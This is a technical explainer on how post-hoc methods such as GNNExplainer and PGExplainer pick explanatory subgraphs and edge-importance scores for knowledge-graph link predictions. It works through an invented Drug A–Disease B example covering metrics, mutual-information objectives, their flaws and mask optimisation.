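# Explanatory Subgraphs and Edge-Importance Scores in Knowledge Graphs

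## Knowledge graphs, link prediction and the kind of explanation sought

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between things. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, located in, Europe) or (Insulin, treats, Diabetes). Machine-learning models trained on such a graph can predict facts that it lacks. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists use predictions from biomedical graphs to help plan laboratory experiments, and someone about to spend months on an experiment will want to know what a prediction is based on. The methods covered here explain a prediction by selecting a few of the graph's own facts, which form an explanatory subgraph. Most methods find this subgraph by giving every edge (a link in the graph, and so a fact) an edge-importance score, which is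 a number for how much the edge matters to one prediction by that method's measure. The main difficulty is telling whether the chosen edges are the ones the model relies on.

### Missing facts and how models rank them

*Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) defines a knowledge graph as a labelled, directed multigraph. The nodes are entities (people, places, drugs), the labels are relations and the edges are facts. "Directed" means that the order of subject and object matters, and "multigraph" means that several edges may join the same two entities. The big public graphs have millions of entities but lack many facts about them. In Freebase, one of the graphs researchers use most, over 70% of the people have no recorded place of birth and over 99% have no recorded ethnicity.

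Link prediction, also called knowledge graph completion, tries to infer missing facts from the facts already in the graph. The model receives an incomplete triple such as (France, located in, ?), scores every entity as a possible answer, and ranks the entities by score. Researchers evaluate the model on true triples held back from training.

Researchers evaluate link prediction by rank rather than plain accuracy because hardly any triples are known to be false. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* that most real graphs follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing triple may be true or false. False positives therefore can't be counted reliably, but researchers can still measure how high a model ranks the held-out answer.

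Take the query (France, neighbour of, ?) with Italy as the held-back answer, and suppose a model produces these invented scores:

| Candidate | Score | Already a known answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 9.1 | yes |
| Portugal | 8.4 | no |
| Italy | 7.9 | held back |
| Japan | 1.2 | no |

The rank of an answer is one plus the number of candidates that outscore it, so Italy's raw rank is 3. But Germany is also a correct answer, and it seems unfair to penalise the model for ranking it above Italy. The usual practice is to skip other known answers, which gives Italy a filtered rank of 2. Ranking also requires a rule for ties. Rossi and colleagues point out that if the right answer always takes the best place in a tie, a model that gives every entity the same score looks perfect.

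Two summary measures turn many ranks into one number. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over the *n* test queries, and Hits@k is the share of queries whose answer lands in the top *k*:

MRR = (1/*n*) Σ 1/rank

Hits@k = (number of queries with rank ≤ *k*) / *n*

If Italy's query has rank 2 and two other queries have ranks 1 and 10, MRR is (0.5 + 1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. Hits@1 is 1/3, Hits@3 is 2/3 and Hits@10 is 1. Higher values are better for both MRR and Hits@k.

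MRR is most sensitive near the top of the list. A fall from first to second place lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from second to third lowers it by only 0.17. This suits grading predictors, but it is more awkward when researchers use MRR to grade explanations by deleting the chosen facts and measuring how far the ranks fall. Lonardi and colleagues give a toy case with two predictions, both initially at rank 2. One explanation method pushes them to ranks 3 and 3, another to 2 and 4. The total movement is the same, but the MRR drops to 0.33 in the first case and 0.38 in the second, so the first method appears to have found the more important facts. Hits@10 does not change in either case.

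Scores also can't be compared directly across graphs, because tenth place is poor among 14 candidates but excellent among 40,000. One model had a higher MRR on Nations, a tiny graph, than on the much larger WN18RR, but it did worse on Nations once Hoyt and colleagues corrected MRR for what random ranking would achieve.

### Models that read the graph and models that have absorbed it

What it takes to explain a prediction depends on where the model keeps its facts. For most of the field's history the leading predictors were embedding models, according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026). An embedding model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and each relation, and it scores a triple from those vectors alone. TransE, an early and simple one, uses

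score(*h*, *r*, *t*) = −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖

where **h**, **r** and **t** are the vectors of subject, relation and object. Training nudges the vectors until France plus "located in" comes out close to Europe. After that the model has no further use for the graph. Every training fact has left some trace in the vectors, but there is no edge to switch off at prediction time. To learn what the model would have predicted without a given fact, one has to delete the fact from the training data and train again, or estimate the result of doing so. Full retraining for every candidate explanation is expensive, so most methods estimate.

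A graph neural network (GNN) takes the graph as part of its input and computes a vector for each node by message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks each layer into three steps. The network first computes a message for each pair of linked nodes from their current vectors and the relation between them. It then pools the messages arriving at each node, for instance by summing or averaging. Finally, it combines the pooled message with the node's old vector to produce a new one. One layer carries information across one edge, so after two layers a node's vector can reflect nodes up to two edges away.

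The nodes and edges that can reach a prediction in this way make up its computation graph. Ying and colleagues build on the observation that this graph, with any features attached to its nodes, contains all the input the network uses for that prediction, so an explanation can be drawn entirely from it. An edge can also be weakened without retraining the network by multiplying the message along it by a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the message unchanged and 0 removes it. A set of these numbers, one per edge, is called an edge mask.

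Saying that a fact mattered means something different for each kind of model. Masking an edge in a GNN shows what the trained network does without that edge in its input, but doesn't remove any influence the edge had on the network's weights during training. Deleting a fact and retraining an embedding model shows what the model would have learned without that fact.

Some predictors mix the two designs. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) describes a very popular arrangement in which a GNN computes a vector for each entity from the graph and a separate scoring function rates each possible link. R-GCN, one of the first models of this type, uses the scoring function of the embedding model DistMult. Its edges can be masked. But R-GCN also learns a separate vector for each node, as *Inductive Relation Prediction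 by Subgraph Reasoning* (2019) notes, so it retains part of what it learned about an entity even when every edge around that entity is masked.

Newer GNNs rely more on the graph. NBFNet, RED-GNN and A\*Net run message passing anew for each query and outperform the older embedding models, according to Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025), in *RAW-Explainer*. NBFNet spreads information through the whole graph from the entity named in the query, and it made this design the dominant one, according to *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026). Developers of knowledge graph foundation models train them on several graphs and test them on others that share no entities or relations with the first, as *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (2026) describes. The edges of the test graph therefore had no part in setting the weights, and the worry about leftover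 influence from training no longer applies.

### A worked example: Drug A and Disease B

One small invented case will serve throughout. A GNN predicts the missing triple (Drug A, treats, Disease B), and its computation graph has five edges:

| Edge | Fact |
| --- | --- |
| e1 | (Drug A, inhibits, Protein P) |
| e2 | (Protein P, associated with, Disease B) |
| e3 | (Drug A, resembles, Drug C) |
| e4 | (Drug C, treats, Disease B) |
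| e5 | (Drug A, causes, Side effect S) |

Two paths lead from the drug to the disease, one through the protein (e1, e2) and one through the similar drug (e3, e4). The edge e5 leads away from the disease. The model's probability for the predicted link depends only on which paths are complete:

| Complete paths | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| both | 0.90 |
| e1–e2 only | 0.85 |
| e3–e4 only | 0.80 |
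| neither | 0.10 |

The numbers are made up, but as is common in real graphs, either path is nearly sufficient on its own.

### Entropy and mutual information

Many of the methods state their goal in the language of information theory, which needs two definitions. Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity *Y* is. If *Y* takes the value *y* with probability *p*(*y*), its entropy in bits is

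*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Let *Y* be the model's yes-or-no answer to whether Drug A treats Disease B. The entropy of *Y* is about 0.47 bits whether the probability of a yes is 0.90 or 0.10, because entropy depends only on how confident the model is, not on which answer it predicts.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a second quantity *X* reduces, on average, the uncertainty about *Y*:

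*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

The last term is the average entropy of *Y* that remains after *X* is known. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the model receives the whole graph or the graph without e1 and e3, which breaks both paths. The model's probability of a yes is 0.90 with the whole graph and 0.10 without those edges. Without knowing the coin's result, yes and no are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the result reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between coin and answer is about 0.53 bits. If the coin decides only whether to keep e5, the probability is 0.90 either way and the mutual information is zero. Ying and colleagues made mutual information between prediction and subgraph the objective of GNNExplainer.

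### What would count as a good explanation

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, separate two demands that one might make of a subgraph. It is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction when the subgraph is all it receives. It is necessary if the prediction changes when the subgraph is taken out and the rest stays. Count the model as predicting the Drug A link whenever its probability is above 0.5. Then:

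| Subgraph | Probability, kept alone | Probability, removed | Sufficient | Necessary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1, e2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | yes | no |
| e3, e4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | yes | no |
| e1, e3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | no | yes |
| e1, e2, e3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | yes | yes |
| all five | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes | yes |

The protein path is sufficient, but removing it changes little because the other path still supports the prediction. The pair e1 and e3 is necessary, since removing it breaks both paths, but it supports nothing on its own and would be a confusing explanation. No pair of edges is both sufficient and necessary. The smallest sets that are both have three edges. One such set is e1, e2 and e3, which contains a complete path and one edge of the other.

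Tan and colleagues show the same conflict between sufficiency and necessity in a molecule that a GNN classifies as mutagenic (likely to cause mutations). The known cause is a nitrobenzene structure. A search for a sufficient subgraph returns that structure plus unneeded edges from other carbon rings. A search for a necessary subgraph returns only three edges, whose removal breaks the structure but which are too few to show it. Because the whole graph is always sufficient, every method also needs some way to favour small subgraphs.

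Both properties concern how the model's output behaves, which does not settle whether an explanation is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process and plausible if it convinces people, and they warn against treating one as evidence of the other. The path e1–e2 is highly plausible because inhibiting a disease-linked protein is a familiar way for a drug to work. If a second model ignored proteins and worked only from similar drugs, the same path would be an equally plausible explanation of its prediction, but an unfaithful one. Pharmacologists' ratings of the two explanations could not reveal this difference. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures plausibility, since people who could already see how the model reasons would not need the explanation.

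They would keep correct answers out of tests of faithfulness for the same reason: a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Kubo and colleagues instead look for the subgraph, within a set number of edges, that best preserves the *true* answer, whatever the model predicted. This is largely the same as explaining the model's prediction when the model is right, but when it is wrong, their method looks for evidence in the graph for a conclusion the model did not reach. Even a perfectly faithful explanation is only about the model. If the model relies on e1 and e2, a laboratory would still have to test whether inhibiting Protein P helps anyone with Disease B, a caution that Lonardi and colleagues also give.

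Researchers cannot directly observe a model's reasoning and compare it with the explanation, so they use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable and prefer to measure degrees of it.

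They also point out that any explanation that gives each part of the input its own importance score assumes that the parts contribute independently. The Drug A model violates this assumption. Removing e1 alone lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80, and removing e3 alone lowers it to 0.85, so e1 scores 0.10 and e3 scores 0.05. If the edges contributed independently, removing both would lower the probability by 0.15, but it lowers it by 0.80.

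## What the mutual-information objective maximises

The single-edge scores for Drug A aren't additive because either path can replace the other. One solution is to rate whole subgraphs instead, which Ying and colleagues designed GNNExplainer to do. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) notes that several later methods adopted its objective. But the loss that Ying and colleagues minimise in practice differs slightly from the objective they start with, and the difference can change which subgraph is selected.

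### From entropy to cross-entropy

Let *G* be the computation graph of a prediction, *G*ₛ a candidate subgraph and *Y* the model's answer. Leaving aside node features, which GNNExplainer can also select, the goal is to maximise

MI(*Y*, *G*ₛ) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *G* = *G*ₛ), with |*G*ₛ| ≤ *K*

The last entropy is the uncertainty in the model's answer when the subgraph is its only input. *K* limits the subgraph's size. Ying and colleagues set *K* to 10 on real graphs. On synthetic graphs, they set it to the size of the correct explanation, which they had planted.

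The network's weights are fixed, so *H*(*Y*) is the same for every candidate subgraph. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the conditional entropy.

Ying and colleagues conclude that the best subgraph in effect maximises the probability of the original prediction. That doesn't follow, because entropy is just as low when the model is confident of the opposite answer. The Drug A model shows the problem:

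| Input to the model | Probability of yes | Entropy (bits) | Cross-entropy with "yes" (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all five edges | 0.90 | 0.469 | 0.152 |
| e1, e2 | 0.85 | 0.610 | 0.234 |
| e3, e4 | 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.322 |
| e5 | 0.10 | 0.469 | 3.32 |

Given only the side-effect edge, the model assigns a 90% probability that Drug A does *not* treat Disease B. This edge gives the same entropy as the full graph. The two complete paths that support the prediction give the highest entropy of the 16 subgraphs with at most two edges, and so rank last.

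The practical version of GNNExplainer fixes this by naming the answer it wants to preserve. It minimises the cross-entropy between a chosen label *ŷ* and the model's output on the subgraph, which for a single label is just

−log₂ *P*(*ŷ* | *G*ₛ)

With "yes" as the label, the loss is 3.32 bits for e5 and 0.234 bits for the protein path, so the protein path correctly ranks higher. Under a two-edge limit, minimising the loss selects the protein path.

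Ying and colleagues justify the switch on the grounds that users often want to know why the model predicts a certain label, not how confident it is. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, make the same switch for efficiency in their method, PGExplainer. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* describes it as a relaxation of a quantity that is hard to optimise. "Relaxation" seems too mild, because the two losses can rank the same subgraphs in opposite orders.

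PGExplainer also uses a slightly different target. Its loss compares the subgraph's output with the whole distribution that the model predicted on the full graph, here 0.90 for yes and 0.10 for no:

−0.90 log₂ *P*(yes | *G*ₛ) − 0.10 log₂ *P*(no | *G*ₛ)

This gives 0.469 bits for the full graph, 0.485 for the protein path, 0.522 for the similar-drug path and 3.00 for e5. The order is the same as with the single label, but the two losses move in opposite directions if a subgraph makes the model more confident than the full graph does. Suppose that deleting contrary evidence raised the probability of yes from 0.90 to 0.99. The single-label loss would fall to 0.014 bits, well below that of the full graph. PGExplainer's loss would rise to 0.68, because it penalises any departure from the original probability, including an increase.

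Minimising either loss by trying every subgraph is impractical for large graphs, because a graph with *M* edges has 2^*M* subgraphs. There are 32 for Drug A but more than 10³⁰ for a graph of 100 edges. Both methods therefore search over random subgraphs, or equivalently over fractional edge weights that gradient descent can adjust. GNNExplainer also replaces the average entropy over random subgraphs with the entropy at the average subgraph. Ying and colleagues defend this with Jensen's inequality, assuming that the entropy is a convex function of the graph, and call the result an upper bound on the original objective. For a convex function, however, the inequality gives a lower bound, and minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that the original objective falls. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that the convexity assumption fails for neural networks. The step therefore rests on their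 experimental finding that it often leads to good explanations.

The loss depends only on the model's output on the subgraph alone, although both groups motivate the objective by deletion, reasoning that an edge is important if removing it changes the prediction a lot. The protein path's loss is 0.234 bits whether or not the similar-drug path exists, so the objective rewards sufficiency but does not measure necessity. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) classify both methods this way in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*. They warn that a sufficient explanation can be too big to be useful. In their example, a model labels a chat group as sport lovers, and a sufficient explanation of that label may cover almost the whole group, including members who only like snacks.

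### Mutual information needs more than one graph

Luo and colleagues define *Y* as the model's prediction on the full graph, which makes *H*(*Y*) 0.469 bits for Drug A. The protein path then scores 0.469 − 0.610 = −0.141 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so the formula must give some other quantity when applied to a single graph.

The objective has no distribution of inputs to average over. A single observation can increase uncertainty, even though observations reduce it on average.

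True mutual information can be calculated over a hypothetical population of drug–disease pairs like this one, in which e5 is always present and the protein path and the similar-drug path are each complete in half the pairs, independently. The average probability of yes is then 0.6625, so the entropy of the answer is 0.922 bits. Learning whether the protein path is complete reduces this to 0.768 bits on average, so that path carries 0.154 bits about the answer. Both paths together carry 0.355 bits. Edge e5 carries none because its presence never varies.

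Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, work out what follows from the population definition for machine-learning models in general. Their method, L2X, looks for a rule that selects *k* features of each input, such that the selected features have the highest possible mutual information with the model's output across all inputs. They prove that the best rule can treat each input separately. For an input *x*, it selects the subset *S* that minimises the expected value of

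−log *P*(*Y* | *x*ₛ)

where *x*ₛ stands for the selected features and the expectation uses the model's prediction on the full input. This has the same form as PGExplainer's loss. So cross-entropy is arguably the more principled choice as well as the more convenient one, and it is plain entropy on a single graph that has no such derivation behind it.

In the theorem, *P*(*Y* | *x*ₛ) is the model's average output over all inputs that share the selected features. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer instead run the network on a graph with the other edges removed. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a general analysis of methods that score features by withholding them, shows why this difference matters. If a method averages the model's output over the conditional distribution of the withheld features given the retained ones, the score for a single input measures, up to a constant, how far the partial prediction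 diverges from the full one. The average of that score over a dataset is the mutual information between the retained features and the model's output. If the method instead sets the withheld features to a fixed default value, this interpretation holds only under the artificial assumption that those features always have that value.

Deleting edges makes "absent" the default. In the population above, averaging and deletion give similar losses against the full prediction for the protein path, at 0.473 and 0.485 bits. For e5 the losses are 0.691 and 3.00 bits. They differ because averaging treats the four other facts as unknown, which leaves e5 uninformative, while deletion treats them as false, which makes e5 look like strong evidence against the drug.

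Averaging seems closer to the open-world reading of a knowledge graph, where a missing fact may still be true. But it requires a probability distribution over graphs, which *Explaining by Removing* notes is unavailable in practice and often hard to estimate. Averaging can also make a feature the model never uses look important because it is correlated with one the model does use. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know how the model works, and it justifies deletion on grounds other than needing less computation. With deletion, however, the score no longer has a clean interpretation in bits of information about the world.

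### Information about the prediction and information about the graph

GNNExplainer selects a subgraph for its information about the model's *prediction* on the full graph. Some descriptions misstate this objective. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) says that the method picks the subgraph that shares the most information with the original graph. *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching* (2023) uses similar wording but adds that the sharing is relative to the trained predictor. Without that qualification, the problem would be trivial, because the subgraph that shares the most information with the full graph is the full graph itself.

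Maximising information about either the graph or the prediction alone gives no reason to remove anything. In the drug population, the whole graph holds 2 bits, one for each path that may or may not be complete. Keeping everything preserves both bits, while reporting only on the protein path preserves one. Information about the prediction also can't fall, on average, as more of the graph is kept. It rises from 0.154 bits for the protein path to 0.355 bits for the whole graph.

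The information bottleneck supplies a reason by treating information about the input as a cost:

minimise *I*(*G*; *G*ₛ) − *α* *I*(*G*ₛ; *Y*)

The positive weight *α* sets how much information about the prediction counts relative to information about the graph. At *α* = 10, one bit about the prediction counts as much as ten bits about the graph. If *α* is very small, the best explanation is empty, and as *α* grows, the explanation can keep anything that helps predict *Y*. Conventions vary between papers. *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning* (2022) puts the weight on *I*(*G*; *G*ₛ) instead, so a larger weight means a more compressed explanation. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) has no weight in its formula and maximises *I*(*G*ₛ; *Y*) under a cap on either the number of edges or *I*(*G*ₛ; *G*).

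Those two caps can give different results. Edge e5 counts as one edge but adds zero bits, because every graph in the population has it. A pure bottleneck would therefore allow an explanation full of edges that all the graphs share, even though a person reading it would object. The bottleneck also makes sense only over a population. If *G* is one fixed graph, there is no uncertainty about it, so *I*(*G*; *G*ₛ) is zero for every subgraph.

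Later papers present GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as instances of the information bottleneck. *LLMExplainer* (2024), for example, treats *I*(*G*; *G*ₛ), the mutual information between a graph and its explanatory subgraph, as a constraint on the subgraph's size. This is a reasonable way to organise the field, but GNNExplainer limits the number of edges and never computes this mutual information.

### Explanations that only signal the answer

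The bottleneck has a flaw that a size limit doesn't cure. Take an explainer for the drug population that follows a simple code: return e5 if at least one path is complete, and return the empty graph otherwise. Its output is always a genuine subgraph, and someone who knows the code can read off the model's likely answer. But e5 has nothing to do with why the model gave that answer. Compare this rule with some alternatives:

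| What the explainer returns | Bits about the graph | Bits about the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| the protein path, where complete | 1 | 0.154 |
| the whole graph | 2 | 0.355 |
| e5 as a signal | 0.811 | 0.348 |

The signal carries almost as much information about the prediction as the whole graph, with well under half the penalty. For any *α* between about 2.3 and 165, it scores better than all three alternatives.

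Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, prove a general result of this kind. It applies to tasks in which some label *h*(*G*), computed from the graph, captures all the information the graph contains about *Y*. Every task with a deterministic label qualifies. (The Drug A model narrowly fails to qualify because its probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 differ slightly, which is why the signal loses 0.007 bits.) For such tasks and any value of *α*, at least one optimal explainer returns graphs that depend on the input only through *h*(*G*), so its explanations add no information beyond the predicted label.

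The proof takes any optimal explainer and replaces its output with a random draw from the explanations it gives to inputs with the same label. The new graph has the same distribution given the label, so it is equally informative about *Y* and has the same expected size. It also reveals no more about *G* than the original did, so it must be optimal too. In fact, *every* optimum contains no information about *G* beyond the label, since such information would increase the penalty and bring no benefit.

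However, the construction does not require the fresh graph's edges to come from the input, so the fresh graph may not be a subgraph. The e5 code avoids this problem only because e5 is in every graph. In a population with no edge common to every graph, an explainer restricted to real subgraphs would have fewer ways to signal, and the theorem does not establish how bad its optimum could be.

Huang and colleagues propose to replace *H*(*Y* | *G*ₛ) with the cross-entropy between the label and the output of the original model on the subgraph:

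minimise *I*(*G*; *G*ₛ) + *α* CE(*Y*, *f*(*G*ₛ))

where *f* is the model under explanation. The entropy term measures how well the *best possible* reader could guess the label from the subgraph, and the best possible reader knows the code. The cross-entropy term puts the original network in the reader's place, and that network has never learned the code. On e5 alone it answers no, at a cost of 3.32 bits. This fits an observation by Ying and colleagues that GNNExplainer tends to return connected subgraphs, because an edge cut off from the prediction can't influence the network's output.

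The remedy, cross-entropy, was already in common use. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both use it, but say that earlier work treated it as an approximation to the bottleneck, while they see it as a repair. So the flaw the theorem identifies is more in the published formula than in the programs people run. Their experiments don't test the repair, because their own method and PGExplainer both train on cross-entropy. Their method, which combines several PGExplainer-style networks, often finds planted patterns better than PGExplainer does, but that gain must come from something else.

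The same failure had already appeared outside graphs, in a trained system. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. A second network, trained alongside the selector, predicted the digit from that pixel with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't contain that much evidence about a digit. The selector had itself classified the image and encoded the result in its choice of pixel.

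Jethani and colleagues favour a different solution. They train the reading network on inputs with randomly chosen parts hidden, so that the choice of what to hide contains no information for the network to learn. They avoid using the original model as the reader because it never saw partly hidden inputs in training, and its output on them may be unreliable. This objection also applies to the fix by Huang and colleagues. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) identifies the model's ability to predict accurately on candidate subgraphs as a critical assumption of the bottleneck approach. Each choice of reader seems to have a drawback. Using the original network keeps the explanation tied to the right model but runs that model on unfamiliar graphs, while a specially trained reader is suited to partial inputs but is a different model.

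Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their repair is hard to apply to self-explaining networks, because the part that selects the subgraph and the part that reads it are trained together. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that many such networks can reach the lowest possible risk with explanations unrelated to how they infer labels.

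The smallest subgraph that preserves the label can reveal little about the model. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, call such subgraphs "trivial explanations". Unlike the trivial explanations that Huang and colleagues describe, these are real parts of the input that do produce the label. In their example, one classifier accepts any graph that has an edge, and another accepts only graphs in which every node has an edge. On every graph that both accept, any single edge is a smallest label-preserving subgraph for either classifier, so these explanations never show which rule the classifier uses.

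Azzolin and colleagues prove that when a label depends only on whether some pattern is present, a smallest label-preserving subgraph keeps that label whatever other parts of the input are added back. The Drug A model is of this type, so once e1 and e2 are present, no further edge changes its yes to a no. But the explanation still omits the similar-drug path, and a model that had never learned to use similar drugs could receive the same explanation.

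### The model's answer or the true one

Cross-entropy needs a label, which the person running the method has to choose. Ying and colleagues explain in a footnote that one can use the model's predicted label to find out why it made that prediction, or the true label to find out how to make the model predict what one wants. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) likewise allows either label as the target of an explanation.

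The choice matters only when the model is wrong. Suppose that Drug A turns out not to treat Disease B, so that the model's yes was a mistake:

| Subgraph | Loss with the model's answer, yes (bits) | Loss with the true answer, no (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e1, e2 | 0.234 | 2.74 |
| e3, e4 | 0.322 | 2.32 |
| e5 | 3.32 | 0.152 |

If the target is the model's answer, the search returns the protein path, and a pharmacologist can then check whether the drug inhibits that protein. If the target is the true answer, the search instead favours e5 or any other part of the graph that completes neither path. That subgraph would have led the model to the correct answer, but it doesn't show what caused the error. Averages over a test set can hide this problem because an accurate model makes few mistakes, and the two targets differ only in those cases.

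Papers are not always clear about which target they mean. Huang and colleagues define *Y* as the true label in both the bottleneck and their repaired version, but they train their explainer against the model's prediction on the full graph. Luo and colleagues use the model's prediction in both the definition and the loss. Kubo and colleagues state explicitly that their target is the true answer.

In link prediction, the true answer often can't be used as the target. Researchers know it for held-out test triples, but the predictions that matter most concern facts nobody has checked. For those, the target has to be the model's own prediction or another answer the user wants to ask about.

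## How a mask over edges is learned

A graph with *n* edges has 2^*n* subgraphs, too many for any program to try on a real knowledge graph. Kubo and colleagues count 272,115 training facts in FB15k-237, a standard test graph drawn from Freebase, so the number of subgraphs has about 82,000 digits. Even with a size limit, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten edges from a hundred. GNNExplainer instead uses gradient descent to adjust one fractional score per edge, which for Drug A means tuning five numbers.

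### GNNExplainer's loop

Ying and colleagues attach one free parameter *w* to every edge of the computation graph. A sigmoid function turns it into a score,

*m* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*))

which stays between 0 and 1 however far *w* moves. The program multiplies the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes are linked) by *m*, which weakens the message along that edge, and runs the trained network on the result. It then works out how the loss would change if each *w* changed slightly, and moves each *w* in the direction that lowers the loss. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

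```
input: trained network f, edges E, label y to explain,
       size weight λ, entropy weight β, learning rate η, steps T

for each edge e:  w[e] ← random number near 0

repeat T times:
    for each edge e:  m[e] ← sigmoid(w[e])
    p ← probability f gives y when m[e] scales each message
    loss ← −log(p) + λ · sum of m + β · average entropy of m
    for each edge e:  w[e] ← w[e] − η · (slope of loss in w[e])

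return m
```

The size penalty pushes every score down equally. The entropy penalty treats each score as the probability of keeping the edge. This penalty is highest at a score of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes scores toward 0 or 1. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes this loop as common to mask-based explainers, which differ in their losses, their penalties, and whether their starting scores are fixed or random.

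### Two steps on the Drug A example

The Drug A model so far has probabilities only for paths that are complete or broken, and a mask also needs an answer for half-strength edges. Let *a* be the product of the scores of e1 and e2, and *b* the product of the scores of e3 and e4. Then

*P*(yes) = 0.10 + 0.75*a* + 0.70*b* − 0.65*ab*

reproduces all four known probabilities. (A real network could respond to half-strength messages quite differently.) Start every score at 0.5, with a size weight of 0.1, an entropy weight of 1 and a learning rate of 4, which is unusually large but makes the movement visible:

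| Edges | Start | After one step | After two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1, e2 | 0.500 | 0.645 | 0.752 |
| e3, e4 | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.727 |
| e5 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.445 |
| *P*(yes) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

At the start, the loss pushes e1 and e2 up with a strength of 0.70, and e3 and e4 with a strength of 0.64. The size penalty pushes each of them down with a strength of 0.1. Because e5 affects nothing, the loss doesn't push it either way, and the size penalty alone pushes it down.

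The similar-drug path becomes nearly redundant as the protein path approaches full strength. With all scores at 1, the loss pushes the scores of e3 and e4 up with a strength of only 0.06, which is less than the size penalty. Without the entropy penalty, these two scores would stop rising and fall to 0, leaving the protein path as the explanation. But by the second step the entropy penalty adds an upward push of about 0.2, so the scores keep rising and the search ends with both paths. This result is worse by the method's own measure, since the loss plus size penalty is 0.51 for the two paths together and 0.36 for the protein path alone (in natural-log units).

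*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* analyses this dependence on the first step. At a score of 0.5 the entropy penalty has zero gradient, so the loss and the size penalty determine whether an edge's score first rises or falls. The entropy penalty then reinforces that movement. If the combined gradient of the loss and the size penalty has the same sign at every score from 0 to 1, the entropy penalty only makes the score converge faster. For e3 and e4 the sign changes within that range, and the entropy penalty changes their final scores.

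The same analysis suggests a substitute for GNNExplainer that needs very little computation. It gives a score of 1 to every edge whose strengthening would raise the model's output for the predicted label, and 0 to the rest. On a synthetic task where a one-layer network decides whether a node has more red or blue neighbours, the substitute's scores had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with GNNExplainer's (1 means the two sets of scores are proportional). For a four-layer network that predicts a node's distance from an infected one, the similarity was 0.85. Few edges changed sign between full and zero strength when networks classified single nodes, but almost all did when they classified whole graphs, so the theory covers whole-graph classification poorly.

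This is a little awkward for Ying and colleagues, who had argued against scoring edges by plain gradients because a gradient on a graph can be very large over a tiny range of edge weights. GNNExplainer takes gradients at many points as the scores change, which offers some protection. But where the substitute works well, a high score mainly means that an edge helps the prediction, and the exact score is a poor measure of how much it helps.

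A low score is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that a fact is irrelevant or that it is evidence against the prediction. If the graph also held a fact that lowered the probability of yes, that fact's score would fall to 0, as e5's does. Running the method again with the opposite label reveals the negative evidence. In the red-and-blue task, subtracting the second set of scores from the first gave a similarity of 0.97 with the raw gradients.

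### What the approximations can break

Treating edges as independent does not raise the lowest average loss that can be reached. If a program keeps each edge independently with probability *m*, the average loss changes linearly with any one *m* while the others are held fixed. At least one best setting therefore has every *m* at 0 or 1, which defines a single subgraph.

The harm occurs during the search, before the mask settles on one path. Suppose a program keeps the protein path half the time and the similar-drug path the other half. Each of the four edges survives half the time, one path is always complete, and the average loss is 0.28 bits. If the edges are instead kept independently with the same probabilities, both paths are broken in 9 draws out of 16, and the average loss rises to 1.98 bits. So a mask can't represent "one path or the other", and the search may have to pass through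 masks that partly break both paths before it reaches either one. Ying and colleagues mention tasks where an edge matters only if another path closes a cycle with it.

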